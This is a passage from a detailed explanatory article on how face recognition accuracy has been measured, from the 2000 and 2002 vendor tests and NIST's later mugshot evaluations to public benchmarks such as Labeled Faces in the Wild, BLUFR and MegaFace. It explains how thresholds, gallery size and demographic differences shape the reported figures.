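By 2000, companies were selling dozens of face recognition systems. *Facial Recognition Vendor Test 2000* (Blackburn, Bone and Phillips, 2001) reports that the government sponsors had seen both vendors and potential customers quote outstanding accuracy figures. The sponsors considered these figures "virtually useless" without details of the tests that produced them. One of their two goals for a new test was to teach people how to present and read such results.

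In that test, vendors compared 13,872 images with each other, and the testers used the scores for separate experiments on factors such as distance, lighting, image compression and head angle. The report tells readers to look for the experiments that resemble their own problem and ignore the others, and warns against simply turning to a chart and picking the winner.

The next test, Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002, was far larger. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2002*, the USA Patriot Act required the institute to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies. Ten companies brought their systems to a naval base in Virginia that summer. Eight of them took the main test, which used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people who had applied for US visas in Mexico. The systems had to find the faces in the photographs themselves, and no participant had seen them before. Each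 system had 11 days to produce about 15 billion scores.

The table below gives the best result for each task on the visa photographs, from the official overview by Phillips and colleagues.

| Task | Setting | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | false match rate of 10% | 96% |
| Verification | false match rate of 1% | 90% |
| Verification | false match rate of 0.1% | 82% |
| Closed-set identification, rank 1 | 800 people | 85% |
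| Closed-set identification, rank 1 | 37,437 people | 73% |
| Watch list, false alarm rate of 1% | 25 people | 77% |
| Watch list, false alarm rate of 1% | 300 people | 69% |
| Watch list, false alarm rate of 1% | 3,000 people | 56% |

All of these figures are for good photographs of cooperative people. A vendor who advertised 96% and a critic who replied with 56% would both have been telling the truth.

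The best results came from three companies, Cognitec, Identix and Eyematic, which verified 87% to 90% of people at a false match rate of 1%, and 79% to 82% at 0.1%. The other five companies verified between 34% and 65% at the 1% rate. The claim that face recognition was 90% accurate was therefore true only of two products, for verification at a false match rate of 1%.

Even the verification figures don't all come from strictly one-to-one comparisons, because Eyematic and Identix normalised their scores against the gallery. The full evaluation report by Phillips and colleagues shows that normalisation raised Eyematic's verification rate by about 9 percentage points at a false match rate of 0.1%. Cognitec achieved its results without normalisation.

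### Why the watch list was hardest

Much of the gap between verification and watch list accuracy arises because each person on the list adds another chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons are independent, keeping the false alarm rate to 1% with 25 people on the list requires a false match rate of at most about 0.04% per comparison, which is stricter than the 0.1% at which the best systems verified 82% of people. With 3,000 people, the false match rate can be at most about one in 300,000, and a threshold high enough to achieve that misses many more of the people on the list.

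NIST lists a watch-list experiment with 25 people in the August 1994 test, then none in its main series until 2002, when the largest list had 3,000. The search results published in between were closed-set. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Supplemental Report* (Grother, 2004) calls closed-set identification "only occasionally applicable" to real uses, but it is convenient for researchers because they don't have to estimate how many of the people searched for are in the gallery.

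The supplement also corrects an error in the 2002 report. The caption of a graph comparing all eight systems on the watch-list task gave the list size as 3,000, but the list had only 800 people. Shorter lists are easier, so the wrong caption made every system look better than it was.

### Larger galleries, older photographs, different people

Phillips and colleagues reported that identification rates fell by about 6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the gallery, and the drop calculated from the best system's figures is about 7. An operator can recover some of the loss by looking through more candidates. In the full gallery of 37,437, the best system ranked the right person first in 73% of searches and among the first 50 in 87%.

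The top systems also lost about 5 percentage points of identification accuracy for each year between the gallery photograph and the one being identified. The testers measured this over only about three years, so the same rate may not hold for a nine-year-old passport photograph.

Accuracy also varied with people's sex and age. For the top systems, identification rates were 6 to 9 points higher for men than for women. The three best systems averaged 62% for people aged 18 to 22 and 74% for those aged 38 to 42. A university using one of these systems to identify its students would probably have had a lower rate than the overall one.

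Grother found a more surprising effect in the results for 639 people born in China who had applied for visas in Mexico. Cognitec's system put the right person first 92% of the time when it searched a gallery of only these 639, and still 91% of the time when it searched the full gallery of 37,437. The corresponding rates for visa applicants in general were 86% and 73%.

Almost everyone in the full gallery had been born in Mexico. Adding tens of thousands of them made little difference to a search for a Chinese applicant, because few looked enough like that person to outrank the right match. The difficulty of a search depends on how many people in the gallery resemble the person in the probe, so the gallery's total size can be misleading.

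### Outdoors and off-centre

A second, smaller part of the 2002 test compared indoor and outdoor photographs. The gallery held indoor photographs of 787 people. At a false match rate of 1%, the best system verified 95% of people from another indoor photograph taken the same day and 54% from an outdoor photograph taken the same day. The three best systems averaged 51% on the outdoor photographs, and the overview's summary gives the figure as 50%.

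Ordinary changes in indoor lighting made little difference to the best systems, so the problem was specific to outdoor pictures. To check whether the mismatch between indoor and outdoor photographs was to blame, the testers tried a gallery of outdoor photographs. The results were about as poor, so they concluded that the outdoor setting itself was the main cause. Anyone planning to put cameras in a street had good reason to discount the visa results.

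Turned heads were another weakness. A promising remedy was the University of Freiburg's "morphable model", which fits a three-dimensional head to a photograph and then generates a front view. With heads turned to the left or right, Identix's system identified 26% of people in a gallery of 87. The rate rose to 84% after the model had processed the same photographs. The vendors hadn't known that the test would include such pictures and hadn't tuned their software to them. The gain was real because the task hadn't changed, but the test used a small gallery and studio photographs taken within five minutes of each other.

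The top three systems scored about 3 points lower with video clips than with still photographs. The clips showed people talking in front of the camera, with the face already large and clear, so the test didn't measure whether video would help in finding a face.

### How much was progress?

The 2000 and 2002 tests used galleries of different sizes, so Phillips and colleagues compared them only on verification, which doesn't depend on gallery size the way a search does. The error rate on comparable indoor experiments fell by about half in those two years, which is better evidence of progress than any comparison of headline identification rates. This drop was part of a longer decline. Phillips and colleagues report that error rates on studio-quality frontal photographs fell by three orders of magnitude over about 20 years.

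A comparison with FERET is harder. In 1997, USC's system identified 57% to 58% of people from photographs taken on another day, in a gallery of 1,196. In 2002, the best system identified 83% in a gallery of 1,600. Better software must explain some of that difference. But the visa photographs were taken with standard equipment, with plain backgrounds and people facing the camera, whereas FERET's set-up varied from session to session. We can't tell from these two figures how much of the improvement came from better photographs.

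### Four rules and three bears

The 2002 test followed four precepts from *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (2000), by Phillips, Martin and colleagues. The people who design and run the test should be independent of the developers. They should keep the test data secret before the test. They should publish the test's design and scoring method. Participants' scores should be spread widely enough to show meaningful differences between them.

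When an independent body runs a test, vendors can't choose one that suits their products. Keeping the test faces secret stops developers from tuning their software to them, so it has to work on new faces. Publication lets readers see what each accuracy figure measures. These rules don't guarantee that a test measures what a buyer needs to know. For example, a fair test of indoor verification doesn't show how well software will work in outdoor surveillance.

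The fourth precept concerns the "three bears problem", Phillips and colleagues' name for the need to make a test neither too easy nor too hard. If a test is too easy, all the systems score near the top, nobody can tell them apart, and developers only fine-tune what they have. If it is too hard, all the systems fail and the testers can't tell which problems are close to a solution. The March 1995 round shows why a single level of difficulty isn't enough. MIT and USC scored almost the same on photographs from the same session, but differed by at least 18 points on photographs from another day.

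FERET included probes at several levels of difficulty and reported the results for each level separately. This took little extra work, because the testers could assemble both an easy test and a hard one from the full set of scores from a single run.

The three bears rule is sound for comparing systems, but it makes absolute scores harder to interpret. Testers choose pictures they expect to produce a spread of results, so the scores depend partly on that choice. Testers also have to make the test harder as the software improves, so scores in successive tests may stay level while the technology gets better, or fall when it hasn't got worse.

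Better software also requires larger tests. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a system that makes one error in 10,000. A test with 100,000 images would produce about ten errors, too few to work out whether age, sex or lighting was responsible. Researchers could analyse such effects in detail in the 2002 test partly because the systems still made many mistakes.

### Cameras, operators and unwilling subjects

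Blackburn and colleagues distinguish three stages of testing. A technology evaluation compares algorithms on stored pictures, as FERET and the main part of the 2002 test did. A scenario evaluation tests a complete product, including its camera, on live volunteers in a simulation of its intended use. An operational evaluation examines the system in actual use. They recommend doing the evaluations in that order and using the results on stored pictures to decide which systems go on to the more expensive tests.

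The 2000 test included a small scenario evaluation of access control. Vendors brought the cameras and lights they would normally recommend, and the testers timed how quickly each system responded to volunteers, first under ordinary ceiling lights and then with a light behind them. The testers kept the evaluation short because a full version would have taken weeks and many more volunteers, and the vendors were paying their own costs.

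The 2002 test used stored pictures, which leave out many of the problems that can occur with a live camera. Every image contained exactly one face. Consular staff had taken the visa photographs with standard equipment, and the heads faced the camera to within 10 degrees. The test therefore couldn't show how often a camera above a busy doorway would fail to capture a person's face. When a system couldn't extract a usable template from a picture, the failure lowered its score, but the test didn't report such failures separately.

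The tests also didn't include human operators. In the electronic mugshot book envisaged for FERET, the software would show an officer the 20 most similar faces, and the officer would make the final decision. FERET measured how often the right face was among the 20, but not how often an officer would pick it out, or would pick someone else when the right face was missing. Phillips and colleagues list user behaviour and the handling of exceptions among the things the 2002 test couldn't address.

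Visa applicants want their photograph to be accepted, whereas someone on a watch list has reason to look down or turn away. The impostors in the verification tests were other people in the collection, and none had tried to resemble the person whose identity the test assigned to them. Grother points out that a real impostor might use cosmetics or even surgery, and that testing against such people on a large scale is difficult. The false match rates of 1% and 0.1% therefore apply to strangers who match by accident, and a system could do much worse against someone trying to pass as another person.

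## Government tests since 2006

NIST held its next vendor test in 2006, and in 2010 and 2013 it measured how well software searched large galleries of police mugshots. It kept the photographs, so in 2018 it could run new software on the unchanged 2013 test. That comparison is the best evidence that the software itself improved, because easier pictures or a smaller gallery can't explain the gain.

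### The 2013 test, repeated in 2018

Progress was slow before 2013. In the previous three years, the Japanese company NEC reduced its misses by about 30%, and the other active developers reduced theirs by about 10%. Developers then replaced their older methods with deep neural networks. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) compared the most accurate software of October 2013 with the most accurate of June 2018 on the same gallery of 1.6 million people.

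| The search succeeds if the right person is | Misses, 2013 | Misses, 2018 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| among the first 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
| the first candidate | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
| above a threshold with a false alarm rate of 0.1% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

NIST's headline was a twentyfold fall in misses between 2013 and 2018, which is accurate for ranked lists. At least 28 developers had software in 2018 that beat the best of 2013. With a threshold, misses fell about sixfold. That is still a very large gain for five years, but much smaller than an operator would expect from the headline.

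### A ranked list or a threshold

A detective with one photograph from a crime scene has time to look through 50 candidates. A driving licence agency may check tens of thousands of applicants a day for duplicate identities, which is too many to review that way, so it needs a threshold high enough that most searches return nothing.

Grother and colleagues tested both kinds of search on a new, harder set of mugshots, with 12 million people in the gallery. The table shows the results for one Microsoft algorithm.

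| Photographs enrolled for each person | The search succeeds if the right person is | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| all earlier mugshots | among the first 50 candidates | 0.06% |
| all earlier mugshots | the first candidate | 0.19% |
| most recent mugshot only | the first candidate | 0.45% |
| most recent mugshot only | above a threshold with a false alarm rate of 0.1% | 15.8% |

The highest of these miss rates is more than 250 times the lowest, for the same software and the same 12 million people. NIST ran about 154,000 searches for people in the gallery. With only the most recent mugshot enrolled, the software failed to rank the right person first in about 700 searches. Applying the threshold raised the number of misses to about 24,000. In nearly all the additional misses, the right person ranked first but scored below the threshold. The main causes were poor photographs, ageing and lookalikes.

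Microsoft's algorithm produced the best ranked lists, but a rival, SIAT-1, missed only 10.7% of people at the same false alarm rate. The same report should therefore have led the detective and the licensing agency to choose different products.

The size of the gallery also matters less for a ranked list. Microsoft's rank-1 miss rate rose only from 0.27% with 640,000 people to 0.45% with 12 million, roughly in proportion to the gallery size raised to the power 0.17. In a ranked list, an added stranger can cause an error only by outscoring the right person, not by setting off a false alarm.

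A ranked list leaves the decision to a reviewer, and Grother and colleagues warn that reviewers make mistakes too. In 2018 they estimated that for at least 10% of images, the right match often came up but its score was too low to tell it from a false one, so a person had to decide. A year later, NIST put the share at 5% or more.

### From 2018 to 2026

NIST now accepts new algorithms continuously and has renamed the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. The published version of the 50-year review by Kim and colleagues (2026) reports that the leading algorithm missed 0.15% of enrolled people in a gallery of over 10 million, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In 2018, the lowest miss rate at that false alarm rate was 10.7%, achieved by SIAT-1 with a gallery of 12 million people. If both figures come from the same mugshot test, the miss rate fell about 70-fold at a strict threshold,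 where earlier gains had been smallest.

Cleaner data may account for part of this. NIST (2021) reported changing its test images to deal with side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls. The change lowered every algorithm's miss rate, although the software was the same. Some people also appear in the mugshot files under two identities. When the software correctly matches the two, the testers count a false alarm, and enough of these raise the threshold needed to keep the false alarm rate at 0.1%.

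Data cleaning cannot explain why newer algorithms do better on the same pair of photographs. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm that Cogent submitted in 2014 scored the pair so low that 48% of pairs of photographs of different people would have scored at least as high. With algorithms that Idemia and Paravision submitted in 2024 and 2025, fewer than one in two million such pairs would have.

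The gains since 2018 are therefore real, but people often quote them without the test conditions. The abstract of the 2025 preprint by Kim and colleagues reports a 0.13% miss rate for "visa-to-border matching" with a gallery of 12.4 million, but gives no false alarm rate. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's page about its own results, lists a gallery of 1.6 million for NIST's visa-to-border search and a mugshot gallery of 12 million. The preprint seems to have combined the pictures from one test with the gallery from another. The published version no longer mentions visas and includes a warning that error rates will be higher in larger deployments.

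Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* (2023) reported that Idemia correctly matched 99.88% "of 12 million faces". The 12 million were the people in the gallery, not the people NIST searched for. The 99.88% probably corresponds to the 0.12% miss rate that Neurotechnology quotes for the best competitor at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Neurotechnology's own algorithm missed 0.65% of people at that false alarm rate and 0.13% in a ranked list. This fivefold gap is far smaller than the 35-fold gap for Microsoft's algorithm in 2018, partly because the false alarm rate was higher.

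IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most categories of the latest round of the search test, including the search of 12 million mugshots. It also said it had cut its errors in visa-to-border searches by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. A border agency would also need to know the error rate, which the announcement doesn't give. A 40% cut could be from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

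### Kiosks, side views and old photographs

*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures for different kinds of photograph. At the end of March 2026, the best system for comparing mugshots missed about one same-person pair in 500, at a false match rate of one in a million. The same system missed about one in 30 when it compared new photographs from a kiosk with enrolled visa photographs. The Federation calls this roughly 18-fold increase fairly typical, and notes that a kiosk is still an easy setting compared with a surveillance camera.

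NIST's webcam pictures are difficult for similar reasons. Staff took them with cheap cameras on adjustable mounts at places where police book detainees. Many faces are turned or have low contrast, and each picture is only 240 pixels square.

The measured rate of improvement in face recognition also depends on the type of picture. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (2025), Brendan Klare of ROC, a company that sells face recognition software, compared the ten best verification algorithms in NIST's tests from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. He found almost no improvement on mugshots. Error rates fell by a factor of 1.3 for pictures from border kiosks, 1.5 for visa photographs matched against border photographs, and more than three for heads turned by over 45 degrees. Given a side view, several algorithms could also find about 95% of people in a gallery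 of 1.6 million full-face mugshots.

Rankings also change with the task. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (2026), a new ROC algorithm had the fourth-lowest miss rate for mugshots but came 14th when the visa photograph showed a head turned by 45 degrees or more. NIST's online table sorts by the visa-to-border error rate by default, and Klare complains that most people treat this as the overall ranking. Only two vendors were in the top ten for every type of image, and one of them was second by average error rate but fifth in the table.

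Even with good photographs, accuracy declines as people age. In 2018, Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched for them with later ones. Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.32% of searches after two years and 1.6% after 18. For an algorithm from Rank One, as ROC was then known, the rates were 2.1% and 15.4%. Algorithms have even more difficulty when the enrolled photograph shows a teenager. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who were enrolled in their early teens and photographed again ten years later.

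All these pictures show people who were at least standing in front of a camera for an official photograph. NIST's Face in Video Evaluation, published separately in 2017, tested face recognition on footage of people who weren't cooperating. Klare wants NIST to make that evaluation part of the continuous programme, because he thinks error rates are still falling exponentially on such footage while some of the existing tests have become too easy. Developers get regular scores for mugshots but not for video, so they have less reason to work on the harder problem.

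### One threshold, different groups

The false match rate also depends on who is being compared. In a study published in December 2019, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people, and found that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. According to Grother's summary of the main results, false match rates at one fixed threshold were higher for women than for men, and were also higher for East Asians, Africans, the old and the very young. The size of these differences varied greatly between algorithms.

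His 2026 slides describe an algorithm whose threshold was meant to give a false match rate of about one in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about one in 24,000 when both came from Eastern Europe and one in 1,550 when both came from West Africa. The Federation of American Scientists gives a more extreme comparison. The top algorithm of March 2025 had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Miss rates varied much less between groups.

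Grother calculates how this affects a search. Suppose a gallery holds 20,000 people from group A and 80,000 from group B. Two strangers from group A falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, two from group B once in 10 million, and strangers from different groups never match. Multiplying each group's rate by the number of its members in the gallery gives the false alarm rate for that group.

| | Group A | Group B |
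|---|---|---|
| People in the gallery | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| False match rate within the group | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| False alarm rate for a stranger | 20% | 0.8% |
| False alarms in 1,000 searches for strangers | 200 | 8 |

The overall false alarm rate of 10.4% is half the rate for group A and 13 times the rate for group B, so it doesn't describe either group accurately. If the operator enrolled another 20,000 people from group A, that group's false alarms would roughly double and group B's would stay the same.

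The largest ratios are uncertain. The Federation notes that narrow groups such as West African women over 65 have less data, and that dividing one noisy estimate by another magnifies the noise. Cameras and lighting may differ between countries, and so may the share of mislabelled photographs, which can look like false matches. Klare told the Federation in a private communication that his company sees a difference of only about 1.5-fold between racial groups in practice, but outsiders can't check this vendor's estimate. Across the ten best systems, NIST's data gave an average ratio of 23 between West Africans and Eastern Europeans, and it would take a great deal of mislabelling to produce that from a true ratio of 1.5. Grother (2024) still listed false matches across demographic groups as a problem that many developers had not solved.

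### A stricter one-to-one test

Klare doubts that mugshot verification has really stopped improving. NIST's searches of large mugshot galleries kept getting more accurate over the same period, and the ten best algorithms differed more from each other in searches than in verification. He suspects that the usual false match rates for verification, one in 100,000 and one in a million, are no longer difficult for the best software. In 2025 he proposed that NIST measure misses at one in 10 million and one in 100 million instead.

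The arithmetic of large galleries supports him. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 12 million people would produce about 12 false matches on average. To keep the false alarm rate to 0.3%, the false match rate would have to be about one in 4 billion if the comparisons were independent. Even Klare's strictest level is therefore much looser than a national search requires. (Some algorithms are an exception, according to Grother, because their false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows.)

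Klare admits that stricter tests would need a lot of data. NIST's demographic work uses over a billion pairs of different people. At a false match rate of one in 100 million, a billion pairs yield only about ten false matches, so a few twins or mislabelled records could determine the result. Twins are a serious problem. In the 2018 test, NIST searched for people whose identical twin was in the gallery, and all five algorithms it tried ranked that twin first at least 99% of the time.

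Progress on mugshots may also have stalled because the remaining errors come mostly from twins, unusable pictures and mistakes in NIST's own records. If so, better software can't remove them. Klare suggests checking whether the top ten algorithms all fail on the same comparisons and, if they do, whether the software or the label is wrong. This seems sensible before making the threshold stricter. He also claims that one-to-one results generalise to nearly every use, but this is too strong, since algorithms with the same verification curve can differ widely in searches.

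### Is face recognition a solved problem?

The current dispute is about how far the NIST results apply to street cameras. Canmetin and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, object to police forces such as London's relying on NIST's benchmark to justify live face recognition. The benchmark's pictures are still and mostly clear, whereas street footage is affected by bad weather, motion blur, crowds and sunglasses. They add that 14% of the images come from webcams, but that even these are easier than real footage.

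Some of the details are out of date. The 14% figure describes the collection that NIST used in 2010 and 2013. By 2018, NIST was testing webcam searches separately, and that year's report also covered 90,000 faces from surveillance-style video. The main objection still holds, because the public usually sees accuracy figures for mugshots, and the 18-fold increase at a kiosk shows how little can be inferred from those figures about other cameras.

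Their objection that 12 million faces are too few is fair for national or internet-wide searches, as Rocher's scaling law suggests. But a watch list of a few thousand people is much smaller than NIST's gallery, so on size alone the street camera's search is easier.

In June 2026, Grother gave computer scientists a talk subtitled "A Solved Problem?". He said that a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the enrolled photograph is not too old (he left the number of years as "X"), nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality falls within what he calls the capture envelope. Liguori (2026), in *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*, summarized the talk as roughly 100% accuracy, "but only when everything lines up". Grother's caveats were twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, demographic differences and the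 details of the application.

The 100% figure comes from a closed-set test, in which the person is always in the gallery, so it leaves out false alarms. This omission matters most for a street camera, because almost no one who walks past is in the gallery.

The capture envelope allows the head to turn or nod by no more than 5 degrees and tilt by no more than 8. Software often succeeds well outside these limits, as Grother showed by adding his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms. They found him from a picture in full profile and from another with his head pitched by 55 degrees. Only one algorithm found him from one of the hardest pictures, ranking him 15th, and none found him from another. However, this test used one man's photographs and counted only misses. Grother also shows that false matches become more common as the head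 turns, and that a face of 32 by 24 pixels can score high against a stranger. The system Pangelinan and colleagues tested, by contrast, almost never matched tiny faces to anyone. Given these conflicting results, an operator can't assume that a poor picture will produce no match rather than a false one.

Grother and his critics disagree less than the public argument suggests. Grother states in his slides that NIST's benchmarks are neither a certification nor a procurement decision. Canmetin and colleagues call the benchmarks invaluable for tracking progress, but object to people applying the results to conditions the benchmarks don't cover. They want independent researchers to have secure access to data from real deployments to find out how well the systems work in those conditions, and they suggest legally binding accuracy standards for high-stakes uses. Some uses have no benchmark at all.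 Banks and government agencies commonly check a customer's selfie against a driving licence or passport, and Klare points out that no continuous public test shows which vendor does this best.

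## Public benchmarks built from web photographs

NIST keeps its test photographs secret, so researchers need other photographs to test their ideas. Since 2007, many have used public benchmarks. Much of the talk of "human-level" face recognition goes back to one of them, Labeled Faces in the Wild.

### News photographs in pairs

By 2006, software did well on some laboratory collections, in which researchers had varied the lighting or head angle in a controlled way, but it still did badly on everyday pictures, according to the survey *Labeled Faces in the Wild* by Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues therefore built the original benchmark, described in a paper with the same title, from pictures that nobody had taken with face recognition in mind. They started with news photographs that a group at Berkeley had gathered from the web and ran a standard face detector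 on them. They then removed duplicates, false detections and anyone they couldn't name, and cropped each picture around the face. This left 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, 1,680 of whom appear more than once.

According to the Labeled Faces in the Wild home page, the only constraint on the faces is that a detector had to find them. This constraint is considerable, because the detector tended to miss faces seen from the side, above or below, and the collection has few of them. Most of the faces are within 20 degrees of facing the camera. Very dark pictures are also rare, because newspapers seldom print them.

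The test consists of 6,000 pairs of photographs. Half the pairs show the same person, so guessing would score 50%. For each of these pairs, Huang and colleagues randomly picked a person with at least two photographs, then picked two of that person's pictures. For each different-person pair, they picked two people at random and one picture of each. They divided the pairs into ten sets. A developer trains the software on nine sets, tests it on the tenth, repeats this until every set has served as the test, and reports the average share of correct answers.

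Scores rose quickly. *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition* (2011), a short report on the engine built by the company Face.com, gives 72% as the first noteworthy result and 91.3% for that engine. By 2015, Google's FaceNet had reached 99.63%, with 22 errors in 6,000 pairs. Five of those errors came from wrong labels in the benchmark, so a perfect system would score about 99.9%.

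The error rate therefore fell about 75-fold on the same pairs with the same scoring rule, which is strong evidence of progress. Some of the progress came from more training pictures. Developers trained on about 10,000 photographs in 2010 and on 4 million by 2014. In an update to the benchmark's rules, Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) wrote that training on pictures from outside the benchmark had made it hard to compare algorithms fairly. Methods also improved. Among systems that used no outside data, one scored 87% in 2013 and another 96% in 2014.

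### What 6,000 pairs can't measure

Three thousand different-person pairs are too few to measure a low false match rate. If the pairs are independent, a system with a false match rate of 0.1% would get all 3,000 right about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would do so about 22% of the time. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a rate of nearly 0.1%, which is far too high for searching a gallery of thousands.

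The usual score, accuracy, doesn't show which kind of errors a system made. A system with 97% accuracy gets 180 of 6,000 pairs wrong. If all 180 are false rejections, its false match rate in the test is zero. If half are false matches, it wrongly matched 90 of the 3,000 pairs that show different people, a false match rate of 3%. Liao raises this second possibility in *Benchmark of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition* as a reason to distrust the score.

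The different-person pairs are also fairly easy. Two people picked at random often differ in sex, age or hair colour, whereas a search of a large gallery compares the probe with everyone in it, including those who look most like the person in the probe. The benchmark's rules forbid such a search, since the software must judge each pair as though no other test pictures existed.

Publishing the test pairs also let developers favor methods that happened to suit those pairs. Huang and colleagues knew that a secret test set would be better, but they released theirs for practical reasons and asked developers to use the final pairs as rarely as possible, ideally once. More than 50 papers later reported improvements on them. Even if each team tested only once, later teams could build on the methods that had already scored well on the same pairs.

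### "Human-level" accuracy

In 2014, researchers at Facebook published DeepFace, a neural network trained on 4 million photographs of about 4,000 people. It scored 97.35% on the benchmark, and the paper's title claimed only that it was "closing the gap" to human performance. The human scores came from a 2009 study by Kumar and colleagues, which showed people the benchmark's pictures in three forms. The table below compares the human scores, as reported in the survey by Learned-Miller and colleagues, with those of three computer systems.

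| Who or what took the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, with the face hidden | 94.27% |
| DeepFace (2014) | 97.35% |
| People, with a close crop of the face | 97.53% |
| People, with the whole picture | 99.20% |
| Megvii (2015) | 99.50% |
| FaceNet (2015) | 99.63% |

The gap between DeepFace and humans depends on the baseline. DeepFace was almost level with people who saw only a cropped face, but it made more than three times as many errors as people who saw the whole picture. *Learning Deep Face Representation* (2014), from the Chinese company Face++, used the cropped-face baseline when it described its system as very close to human performance. That choice is defensible because face recognition software usually works on a crop too.

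People scored 94% even with the face hidden, when they could see only hair, body and background. Many of the pictures show celebrities, whom people may know by their hair or clothes, and two photographs from one event may share a background. The human scores therefore measure more than the ability to compare two unfamiliar faces. People who had never seen these celebrities might well have scored below DeepFace, but the 2009 figures are not enough to show whether they would have.

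DeepFace scored below both human baselines that included the face, and its paper described the result as "closing the gap" with human performance. Some later accounts nevertheless said it had beaten humans. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) listed DeepFace among the systems "surpassing human performance" on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Raji and Fried describe it in one passage as the first model to beat human performance at verification and in another, correctly, as the first deep-learning model to approach it.

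It probably wasn't the first system to rival people, either. Kim and colleagues cite 2007 research in which algorithms beat the average person at matching pairs of faces, especially when the pairs were easy.

By 2015, FaceNet and Megvii had beaten even the higher baseline. Their scores show only that software made fewer errors than people on these 6,000 pairs. Nobody has a comparable human score for searching a gallery of a million. The first version of *MegaFace* (2015) describes an attempt to measure how well people do at scale, and notes that even designing a practical experiment is hard when people have to sort thousands of faces.

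### The same photographs at a stricter threshold

In *A Benchmark Study of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition*, Liao, Lei and colleagues (2014) used the same photographs in a new protocol, BLUFR. It compares every test picture with every other one, instead of using 3,000 chosen same-person pairs and 3,000 chosen different-person pairs. In each of ten trials, the software trains on 1,500 people and is tested on the other 4,249. Each trial includes about 157,000 same-person pairs and 47 million different-person pairs. A false match rate of 0.1% therefore corresponds to about 47,000 false matches instead of three, so testers can measure it properly.

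BLUFR also includes a watch-list task. The gallery holds one picture each of 1,000 people. The software searches it for matches to 4,350 other pictures of those people and 4,357 pictures of people who are not in the gallery.

Liao and colleagues tested three ways of describing a face and seven learning methods. In their headline results, the software verified only 41.66% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%, and on the watch-list task it found only 18.07% of listed people at a false alarm rate of 1%. The watch-list task was harder mainly because, with 1,000 people in the gallery, a false alarm rate of 1% requires a false match rate of about one in 100,000.

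The new question was one of several differences behind the drop in accuracy from 97% to 42%. The systems that scored 97% had learned from huge outside collections, while those tested on BLUFR had learned from 1,500 people. BLUFR also weights people differently. Someone with 100 pictures contributes 4,950 same-person pairs, while someone with two contributes one, so the results depend heavily on a few much-photographed people. Liao and colleagues also subtracted the standard deviation across the ten trials from each average to penalise erratic systems.

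*Face Search at Scale* (2015) allows a cleaner comparison because it reports both scores for one system. The system classified 98.23% of the standard pairs correctly, an error rate of about one in 57. Under BLUFR, at a stricter threshold with a false match rate of 0.1%, it verified 87.65% of same-person pairs and rejected the rest, about one in eight.

The same result is evidence of progress, because BLUFR's verification rate rose from about 42% to 88% in a year on the same photographs and at the same false match rate. More training data contributed to the gain.

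### From celebrities to identity cards

*Naive-Deep Face Recognition* (Zhou, Cao and Yin, 2015) describes a fairly simple ten-layer network that Megvii, the company behind Face++, trained on celebrity photographs from the web. Megvii collected 5 million pictures of about 20,000 people, removed everyone who appeared in the Labeled Faces in the Wild benchmark, and trained the final system on the 10,000 people with the most pictures. The system made 30 errors on the benchmark's 6,000 pairs of photographs, an accuracy of 99.50%.

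Zhou and colleagues then tested the system on photographs of Chinese people, collected offline to imitate a security check of someone's identity. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, it accepted only 66% of same-person pairs, so about a third of honest customers would have failed the check. Zhou and colleagues wrote that this didn't meet their application's requirements.

Both the pictures and the threshold had changed. Many of the rejected pairs showed a person at different ages, which the training pictures rarely did. Zhou and colleagues describe the celebrities in those pictures as "smiling, make-up, young, and beautiful". The threshold was also far stricter than any that 3,000 different-person pairs can test. The paper gives no result for the identity photographs at a looser threshold, so readers can't tell how much of the drop each change caused. It also doesn't give the number of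 people or pairs in the new test.

Zhou and colleagues showed the failed pairs to people, who got 90% of them right on average. The researchers concluded that the software was still far from human level at this task. But people saw only pairs that the software had got wrong, so the experiment couldn't reveal pairs that the software gets right and people get wrong. If most of the failures were false rejections, as the strict threshold suggests, someone who always answered "same person" would also have done well. The experiment shows that the pictures contained enough information for a better decision, but it doesn't give a human accuracy rate comparable to the 66%.

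### A million strangers

The University of Washington's MegaFace benchmark, released in 2015, varied only the size of the gallery. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues collected about a million faces of more than 690,000 people from Flickr to use as "distractors", meaning faces of people the software isn't looking for. They added one photograph of a celebrity to the gallery and searched for it with another of the same person. They did this for 80 celebrities, with 50 photographs each, and repeated the searches with 10 distractors, then 100, and so on up to a million.

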